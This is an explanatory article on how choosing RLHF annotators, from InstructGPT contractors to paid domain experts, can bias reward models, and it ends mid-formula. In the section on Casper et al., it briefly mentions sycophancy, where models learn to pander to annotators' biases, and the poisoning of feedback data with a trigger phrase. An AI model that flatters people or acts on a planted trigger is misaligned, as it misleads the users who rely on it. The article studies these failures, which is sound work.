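# Selection bias from skilled and expert annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback

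## How does RLHF depend on the people who give the feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model begins by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That makes it fluent, but it will continue a bad or harmful text as readily as a good one. In RLHF, which comes afterwards, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method is attractive because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down the rules for one.

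Annotators are paid to compare or rate model outputs. Some papers call them labelers, raters or evaluators. The annotators whose judgements go into one dataset are its annotator pool, which can be very small. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors based on their results on a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Developers who pick annotators for skill may unintentionally also be picking them for their values.

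### One prompt, from question to tuned model

Suppose a user writes, "I took two paracetamol for a headache this afternoon. Can I have a few glasses of wine tonight?" The model produces two answers. Both give a maximum daily dose and describe the risk of liver damage, but the cautious answer tells the user not to drink, while the permissive one leaves the decision to the user. An annotator reads both and picks one. The record of that choice is called a preference label, and in its simplest form it contains the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator picked.

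Developers use many thousands of such labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that annotators are more likely to choose. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at once. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons, all from one person's reading of one prompt. Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor because of cost.

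In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. The reward model stands in for the annotators on questions they never saw. If the annotators tended to prefer cautious answers about the wine, the reward model may well also favour caution on questions about cycling without a helmet or rewiring a lamp.

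OpenAI's contractors also shaped the model before they compared any of its answers. OpenAI first had them write good answers, then trained the model to imitate those answers.

### The formulas

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as follows:

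$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how well $y$ answers $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number $z$ into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

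Nobody can observe $r$ directly. Developers estimate it with a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, by making this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of preference labels, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A label adds little to the loss when the winner already scores well above the loser (0.13 for a lead of 2) and much more when the winner scores well below it (2.13 for a deficit of 2). If many annotators judge the wine question and 70% pick the cautious answer, the loss on that pair is lowest when the cautious answer leads by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so the gap in scores directly reflects how the annotators split.

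Tuning the language model against these scores needs a brake. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the annotators judged, and without a restraint language models often learn to produce high-scoring nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible policy under that penalty ("policy" being the term for the language model as a rule for choosing answers) is

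$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the tuned probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward / beta).

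Annotators' influence is limited because their approval multiplies the probability the starting model gave an answer, so an answer that model would almost never write needs a very large reward to become common. Within that limit, a modest majority among annotators can become an overwhelming one in the tuned model's answers. Suppose the cautious and permissive answers start out equally likely, and the cautious answer's reward is 0.85 higher. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model reproduces the pool's 70–30 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of the cautious answer are about 4,800 to 1.

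Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared their tuned models with the optimum and found a significant gap after two million training samples. Longer training largely closed it. They used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles, but they also rescaled their rewards, so the 4,800 illustrates only the direction of the effect.

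Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the same labels without a separate reward model.

### One reward function for a whole pool

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, with no term for who was judging. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the usual assumption that there is one human, whose wishes match one reward function, and that each piece of feedback is that human's response to an example plus random noise. This treats 40 contractors as one person whose judgements vary at random. They call this model misspecified, object that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and propose a version in which each judgement comes from someone drawn from a distribution of people.

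Treating disagreement as noise hides whether annotators are indifferent or divided. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so two of them would pick different answers on more than a quarter of comparisons. An even split can arise because everyone finds the two answers equally good and picks at random, or because half the pool firmly wants a warning and the other half firmly wants to be left to decide. Without the annotators' names, the labels look the same in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal scores.

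Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". They prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The average is taken over the people who supplied the labels. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students with college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other answers to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Training doesn't account for this difference because a preference label records only which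 answer a person chose, not how much the choice mattered to them.

The annotator pool is in effect a sample, even if nobody intended it to be. A sample needs a target population, which here means the people whose judgements the training is supposed to reflect, such as the model's users. Developers can train a model without naming that population. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that technical reports often leave the reasons for choices such as annotator selection partial, implicit or unstated. Ouyang and colleagues are more open than most. They write that they aligned their model to their contractors, to themselves, since they wrote the instructions, and to the customers who sent the prompts, and they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that every preference benchmark, used to test models, also depends on who was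 hired to label it.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a pool and its target population caused by how the pool was chosen. The textbook case is a 1936 opinion poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine. It mailed about 10 million mock ballots, got nearly 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency with 54% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the well-off. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, used a 1937 Gallup survey and found that voters with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt too. The prediction was wrong mainly because of who replied, as most of Roosevelt's supporters never returned their ballots. Even when the invitation list is reasonable,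 a pool can become biased through who drops out and who stays.

Collecting more responses does not correct selection bias. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, studied a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and at one stage it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. A carefully drawn panel of about 1,000 people tracked the official figures well. Part of the error arose because the Facebook sample had too few people without a college degree, by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. The researchers say this cannot account for all of the error.

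They also break a survey's error into three factors that multiply together: how varied the population is, how small a part of it the survey covers, and the correlation between whether a person is in the data and how that person answers. If the correlation is zero, so is the error. A pool of pharmacist annotators therefore skews the labels only on questions where pharmacists tend to prefer different answers from everyone else. Pollsters could check their vaccine figures against official counts, but a developer rarely has a count of what users would have preferred.

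### Fact, craft and value

Developers sometimes want a skew, depending on what the annotator is judging. The wine question involves judgements of fact, craft and value.

Whether a stated maximum dose of a medication is correct does not depend on who is asking or how many people believe it, and a pharmacist will catch an error that most people would miss. Coyne uses medication dosage as the standard case for choosing annotators by expertise. Public opinion is the wrong target for such questions. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. When experts and the public disagree about a dose, it is mostly because the experts know more.

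Skill helps annotators judge whether an answer is clearly written or code is easy to follow, because practised writers and programmers notice faults that others miss. Care also matters. Ziegler and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the tuned model's news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, though the model was copying whole sentences from the articles. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and concluded that the annotators' notion of quality differed from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn.

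But skilled people also disagree about which answer is best. When the same researchers picked the best of four texts on tasks involving tone and summarising, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Quality also depends on the reader. Terse code that is clear to an experienced programmer can baffle a student, so a pool of experts may reward writing that suits experts.

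Whether the answer should urge caution or respect the user's choice is a question of value. A pharmacist can say how likely harm is at a given dose with a given amount of wine, but pharmacology does not determine how much of that risk an adult may reasonably accept for a pleasant evening. People who agree on every fact can still choose different answers. Here an expert's training gives no obvious reason to count the expert's preference above the user's, and if the annotator pool differs from the target population, the difference may simply be selection bias. Coyne similarly treats offensiveness as a matter of what a community thinks, for which the natural annotators are a representative group from that community.

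In practice, annotators often record only one overall preference between two answers. Suppose one answer about a medicine permits drinking alcohol but gets the maximum dose wrong, while a more cautious answer gets the dose right. If a pharmacist picks the cautious answer because of the dose, the label also counts in favor of everything else in that answer, including its advice not to drink. If correct answers also tend to be the cautious ones across thousands of prompts, the reward model has little basis for separating accuracy from caution. Some datasets contain more detailed labels. MultiPref, a public collection labeled by both experts and crowdworkers (annotators hired through open online platforms, without professional credentials for the subject), records separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and has four annotators judge each pair of answers. To imitate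 typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of the four annotations for each pair, chosen at random.

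## Who gives the feedback, and how are they chosen?

Most of what outsiders know about how developers choose annotators comes from four papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022. The papers describe the selection step by step, which developers rarely do any more. They are dated, however, because the models they describe are obsolete and AI companies in 2026 also buy feedback through recruiting firms that supply lawyers, doctors and engineers.

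### OpenAI's early annotators

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI left the hiring of annotators to Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They sent Scale the comparisons to be labelled, along with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had made themselves. Scale taught the task to a few annotators it trusted and had them label a large number of texts. It then took the items on which several of these annotators agreed, mixed them into its freelancers' real work as test items, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. At first, the freelancers couldn't tell the test items from the real work.

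This screening tests people on cases where insiders already agree, so it is a weak measure of how they handle close calls. The labels also didn't match the researchers' judgement well. When asked to choose the best of four texts, a researcher and an annotator picked the same one between 38% and 46% of the time, depending on the task, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted their model to write summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired annotators through the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge and the freelancing platform Upwork, then paid them to practise on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum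 standards for speed and for agreement with them. Admitting annotators by how often they agree with the developer's own researchers is agreement screening. Afterwards, the researchers kept in touch with the annotators through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements, and fired the lowest performers.

The annotators did well when judged by their agreement with researchers. On one set of pairs, they chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. So a high agreement rate can come from people talking until they share a standard, as well as from individual skill.

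It is less clear whether screening annotators improves the reward model. Stiennon's team found that leaving out labels from annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not help, and that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate. But all these annotators had already passed the first screening, so we can't infer what the people who failed it would have contributed.

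### The InstructGPT screening test

InstructGPT had to handle almost any request a customer might type, including sensitive ones. Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. They found candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and assessed them on four criteria:

- Flagging sensitive text. The researchers went through a set of prompts and answers and marked those that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. Candidates marked the same set. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers.
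- Ranking answers. Candidates ranked several answers to real customer prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own rankings. The soft cutoff was again 75%.
- Writing answers to sensitive prompts. The prompts needed a nuanced reply, and the researchers graded each one from 1 to 7. The soft cutoff was an average of 6.
- Self-assessment. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire on demographic criteria, and the researchers used this question to put together a team that covered a broad range of areas. It had no cutoff.

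The researchers made the final choice subjectively, though from anonymised data. The first three criteria measure candidates against the researchers' own opinions, so someone who sees nothing sensitive in a political joke could lose marks for having different values. None of the three separately tests whether a candidate can tell a true answer from a false one.

Ouyang's team kept the group of contractors to about 40 because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the work full time. As in the summarisation project, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. They also revised the instructions during the project. When producing training labels, the contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

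Screening did not make the contractors agree with one another more often. The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers without any test, to see whether people who had not trained the model would like its answers. Members of that group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors.

### Who the annotators were

Both OpenAI teams sent their annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey.

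| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 21 | 19 |
| Nationality | American 45%, Filipino 30%, five other nationalities at 5% each | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities at 5% each |
| Age | 20–29: 43%; 30–39: 24%; 40–49: 24%; 50–59: 10% | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35–44: 11%; 45–54: 11%; 55–64: 5% |
| Highest education | High school 14%, undergraduate degree 57%, master's 23%, doctorate 5% | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's 37%, doctorate 0% |

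About half of the InstructGPT contractors answered a demographic survey. Of those 19 people, 17 had a degree, 14 were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. With so few respondents, each person changes a figure by roughly five percentage points, and the contractors who didn't answer may have been different. Ouyang's team describe their contractors as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. That description fits the survey answers on ethnicity better than those on nationality, where Americans and Filipinos together made up only 39%.

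Neither team published anything on its annotators' politics, religion or income, which would probably tell us more about their values than their age does.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic chose people differently. They recruited crowdworkers through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the better of two answers at each turn. The researchers then read samples of the conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were most sophisticated, meaning that they put detail and energy into varied topics. They reasoned that someone who writes well and gets an interesting conversation out of a model will probably judge its answers well too.

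Bai's team did not select crowdworkers for agreement with the researchers. When the team checked afterwards, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, well below the 77% in the Reddit project. Some of that gap may come from the task, since a summary can be checked against the original post, while an open-ended conversation has no comparable source. The team's selection method was still biased towards people who write fluent English and enjoy long, detailed exchanges, and such people may also like long, detailed answers.

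### The move to professionals

According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale AI asked Mercor in early 2024 to find 1,200 software engineers. Mercor had started in 2023 as a staffing agency that used language models to read CVs and interview candidates. After more requests like this, it became a supplier of training data.

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work and explains why AI companies wanted professionals for it. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write one.

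A domain expert is someone a developer hires because they have training or work experience in the subject they will judge. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reported that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers and with music students from the Juilliard School. Journalists do similar work, including one for Meta. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this work to editing, because they judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. Dzieza also found advertisements for chefs, private investigators and police sergeants, and one for an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers.

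The size of this workforce is hard to establish because the figures come from the firms selling its labour. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, a description that would fit most of the InstructGPT contractors. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, senior McKinsey project leaders and musicians with platinum records, but a buyer can learn little about the typical annotator from these examples.

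Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Spread over 30,000 experts, that is about $350 each per week. At $50 an hour, this would pay for seven hours of work, so the job is probably occasional or part-time for many of them.

That $50 is the median advertised rate in early December 2026 in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's tally of 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. It gives the typical range as $35 to $150. Some offers are much higher, such as the $400 an hour for attorneys in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay also varies between firms. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists Surge AI at $300 an hour and Volga Partners at $24. Two datasets labelled "expert"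 could therefore come from people in very different positions. These are all advertised rates, and actual earnings may be lower.

### Experts who write rubrics

Professionals still compare and rate answers, but many now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project of several hundred people. They made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

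The work can also be more elaborate, such as grading other people's rubrics or writing out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Some projects accept only questions that the current model gets wrong. In what Mercor calls "world-building", a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers acts out a company project, such as a fictional mining company's decision about whether to go into data centres, and produces a hundred or more documents for it. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with rubrics for grading them.

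In a simple version of rubric scoring, an answer $y$ earns points for each criterion it meets:

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points the expert gave criterion $i$, and $m_i(y)$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a pharmacist writes a rubric for the question about paracetamol and wine, with 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for mentioning liver damage and 4 for advising the user not to drink. The cautious answer scores 12 out of 12 and the permissive one scores 8. If the pharmacist had given the last 4 points for leaving the decision to the user, the cautious answer would score 8 and the permissive one 12.

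When developers train on such scores, $s(y)$ takes the place of the reward. The author of a rubric then has more influence over how the model answers a prompt than an annotator who compares two answers does, because the same criteria apply to every answer the model tries. But a rubric can also separate fact from value, which a single preference label can't. For example, a developer can change the line about drinking without changing the one about the dose. The developer could also consult users about the value criteria and have the pharmacist write the factual ones.

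OpenAI has described some of its own expert panels. For *HealthBench* (2025), a dataset for testing models on health questions, not for training them, Arora, Wei and colleagues worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians helped with its mental health work, including by writing ideal answers and rating the safety of the model's answers.

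### The filters between a person and the dataset

Developers and their suppliers select annotators by setting requirements for credentials, agreement, consistency and language. Pay, working hours and turnover also affect whose judgements end up in a dataset, whether or not anyone intends it.

Recruiters in the expert market look at credentials first. Katya's application to Mercor began with a video interview by an AI system that asked specific questions about her CV, and the offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. A CV shows what someone has studied or done, but not whether they judge a chatbot's answers well, which the older agreement tests were meant to measure.

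A consistency check tests whether an annotator's standards hold steady and match those of colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare people on the same items. They also kept repeating one type of comparison, between human summaries and those of an early model, and found that annotators' standards drifted little over the months.

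Language and location narrow the pool further. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak. AITraining.jobs lists only 18% of roles as open to applicants worldwide, so many experts can't apply for most of them. Bangladeshis were one of the two largest nationalities in the InstructGPT survey.

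Selection also depends on who wants this work and can start it at short notice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One of Katya's offers arrived early on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. Later, managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A doctor with a full clinic can hardly work like that. An expert pool recruited this way will have a larger share of people who are short of work than the profession as a whole.

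The pool changes again after hiring, depending on who stays. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in an essay featured by Longreads that seven projects on four platforms hired and then fired her between February and April 2026. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies such as Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling rates. Managers replaced people who could not keep up with new recruits. The people who stay work fast and can accept the pay, neither of which has much to do with expertise.

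Pressure can also make the labels less reliable. On one project, the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A retail specialist struggling to keep up switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write questions that chatbots would fail. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. All the data firms strictly forbid this because they sell human expertise, and work produced this way partly reflects a chatbot's judgement.

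### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2022 paper reported the number of contractors, where they came from, how OpenAI tested them, the cutoffs, the survey results and excerpts from the instructions. The system cards that developers publish with new models have been much briefer. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025), the training data includes material from users, human trainers and researchers. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the company finds workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and expects those platforms to pay fairly. Neither card specifies how many people took part, where they live, how they were chosen or what share were domain experts. Developers have been more open about panels of physicians, whose credentials make a model look more trustworthy, than about the other people who supply feedback.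 Coyne's findings on technical reports suggest that little had changed by 2026.

The annotators can't easily supply the missing information. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, but its managers call the paying company "the client", and projects have code names. Dzieza found that workers who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some worry so much about breaking these rules that they replace even the code names on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe". Outside researchers therefore can't tell which annotators trained which model, so they can't compare a model's annotators with its users.

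## What did Casper et al. (2023) list as open problems in choosing evaluators?

By 2023, many people who worked with RLHF knew its faults, but little public work had brought them together. Casper and colleagues reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted the faults into 23 problems. Ten concern collecting human feedback, five concern the reward model, six concern the policy, and two arise from training the reward model and the policy together.

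Casper et al. (2023) discuss annotators mostly under problems with human feedback, and they put the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function under problems with the reward model. They therefore treat hiring the right people and combining their judgements as separate problems.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Each problem has one of two labels. Developers could address a tractable problem with better methods while still doing RLHF. A fundamental problem needs a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so developers must either avoid it by using something else or compensate with other safety measures. Better RLHF may still ease a fundamental problem. (One sentence in the survey has apparently lost a "not" and reads as if RLHF could fully solve these problems, but the discussion at the end makes the meaning clear.)

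Casper et al. acknowledge that their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is "soft". For example, they classify careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, although nothing will eliminate them. An appendix briefly explains each label. Five of the listed problems directly concern whom developers hire.

| Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
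|---|---|---|
| It is difficult to select representative people and get good feedback from them | Tractable | Developers can study and improve how they select and train annotators |
| Some annotators have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | The same |
| People judge difficult tasks poorly | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, so people can't properly judge superhuman models on complex tasks |
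| Feedback involves a tradeoff between cost and quality | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This is a limitation of AI alignment in general, not just of RLHF |

Casper et al. (2023) give little reason for labeling two of the problems tractable. They say that selection can improve, but not how, or how a developer would know that it had. They also apply the fundamental label to very different obstacles. A larger budget eases the tradeoff between cost and quality but can't make people with opposed values agree.

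### How the problems pull against each other

Casper et al. (2023) cite evidence that people judge difficult tasks poorly, some of it from fairly ordinary work. In Saunders et al. (2022), annotators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. Perry et al. (2022) found that people overlook security holes introduced by AI coding assistants. A security engineer would probably catch more of those holes, which is a reason to hire experts.

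Casper et al. (2023) leave open how best to select and train annotators, and they want reward models to account for annotators' different levels of expertise. Their main worry is models that outperform everyone, a problem that using expert annotators only postpones. They do not claim that hiring domain experts skews a model's values.

A pool of security engineers or pharmacists, however, leaves out most of the people a general chatbot serves. The developer could hire both experts and a cross-section of users, but could then afford fewer comparisons. Suppose a pharmacist's label costs five times as much as a layperson's. A budget that covers 10,000 comparisons by one layperson each would cover 2,000 by one pharmacist each. It would cover only 1,000 if the developer wanted a pharmacist to check the facts and five laypeople to show how opinion divides. Casper's team expect tight budgets to push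 companies towards free data from their products' users, which can be biased or poisoned. A malicious user could, for instance, reward harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears.

The two tractable problems also conflict. Some members of the public hold harmful opinions, so screening those people out makes the pool less representative. Someone must also decide which opinions are harmful, and the InstructGPT researchers used their own judgements as the standard for sensitive text. Not screening is also risky, because language models can learn to pander to their annotators' biases, which is called sycophancy. According to the survey, RLHF can make sycophancy worse, but it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

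Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar conflict between representativeness and reliability. They argue that developers pick annotators from similar backgrounds to get consistent labels, and so capture a narrower range of values. This is plausible, but InstructGPT fits it poorly, since its screened contractors agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened group did. *Position* also gives a rough figure for current practice, 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, while InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

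### From a screening test to "a clear selection effect"

In the entry on representative people, Casper and colleagues write that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF and that the exact cause "remains unclear". They add that OpenAI selected annotators for agreement with its researchers, which in their view "suggests a clear selection effect in the preference data collection process".

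The screening can explain the political bias only if it changed who was in the pool and those people preferred different answers than other people would have. Training must also have carried that difference into the model as a political leaning.

By 2023, OpenAI had published its criteria and cutoffs for screening annotators, and candidates who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be selected. But OpenAI did not publish the rejected candidates' answers, so outsiders could not tell which way the screening had shifted the annotator pool, or how far.

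The survey also describes OpenAI's annotators as roughly 50% Filipino and Bangladeshi and roughly 50% aged 25 to 34. The published figures are 44% and 47%, from only 19 respondents. For Anthropic, it reports that 68% of the people hired were white, compared with 82% of the initial pool. These numbers suggest that the pools differed from the general population, but they don't directly measure political views. It isn't obvious why a pool with many Filipinos and Bangladeshis would move a model towards a particular side in American politics.

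The evidence for a political shift was mixed. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from US opinion polls to nine language models, some tuned on human feedback and some untuned, but not to ChatGPT. OpenAI's untuned models matched the views of moderate and lower-income Americans best, while its tuned models tended to match liberal, educated and wealthy Americans best. The tuned models matched even liberals and high earners less well than the untuned models did, but in the two newest tuned models, the match with conservatives and low earners had fallen further. A tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the untuned ones, so human feedback does not always have this effect. Santurkar's team noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled InstructGPT's contractors, but warned against concluding that their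 method had recovered the annotators' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed who annotated for its commercial models.

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, asked ChatGPT to respond to 630 political statements. They found a left-libertarian, pro-environmental leaning that held up when they reworded, reordered or translated the statements. But they had no version from before RLHF to compare it with, so their results can't show that RLHF changed anything. They suggested that the leaning might come from web text, the human trainers or OpenAI's content filters.

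The steps in between were conjecture. Testing them would have required training the same model on labels from different pools of annotators while keeping everything else the same, and the survey cites no such experiment on political views. The instructions given to annotators were a rival explanation. Casper's team call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice" and note that nobody had published research on its effects. At OpenAI, the same researchers wrote the instructions and set the standard for the screening test, so even if the model had moved towards their views, outsiders could not have told whether the instructions or the screening was responsible.

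### What a representative pool would leave unsolved

Calling representative selection tractable assumes the developer knows whom the pool should represent. The survey compares annotators with "the general population" without specifying a country. A pool can match adults in the United States, adults worldwide or ChatGPT's users, but not all three at once, and the developer can't determine which is right by improving the sampling.

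Suppose the developer wants evaluators to represent its users, and the pool matches them perfectly. On the earlier question about paracetamol and wine, 60% of users mildly prefer the cautious answer, valuing it at 0.6 and the permissive one at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% have no use for the cautious answer, so they value it at 0 and the permissive one at 1. The cautious answer averages 0.36 and the permissive one 0.64, so the permissive answer is much better for users on average.

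Whether RLHF finds the better answer depends on how consistently people choose, and a more consistent pool can give a worse result. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the two answers' values multiplied by a number $k$. A larger $k$ makes choices follow values more closely. At $k = 10$, people who mildly prefer the cautious answer pick it 88% of the time, and the others almost never do. The cautious answer wins about 53% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. At $k = 5$, people with the mild preference pick the cautious answer only 73% of the time, and the permissive answer wins 56% of comparisons. Inconsistency helps here because people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they feel.

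Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem in general. In their model, comparisons come from the true user population and there is no limit on how many the developer collects. They divide the best achievable average value by the average value that a training method actually delivers, and call the result distortion. If each user gives only one comparison, then for every method there is some population on which the distortion is at least

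$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

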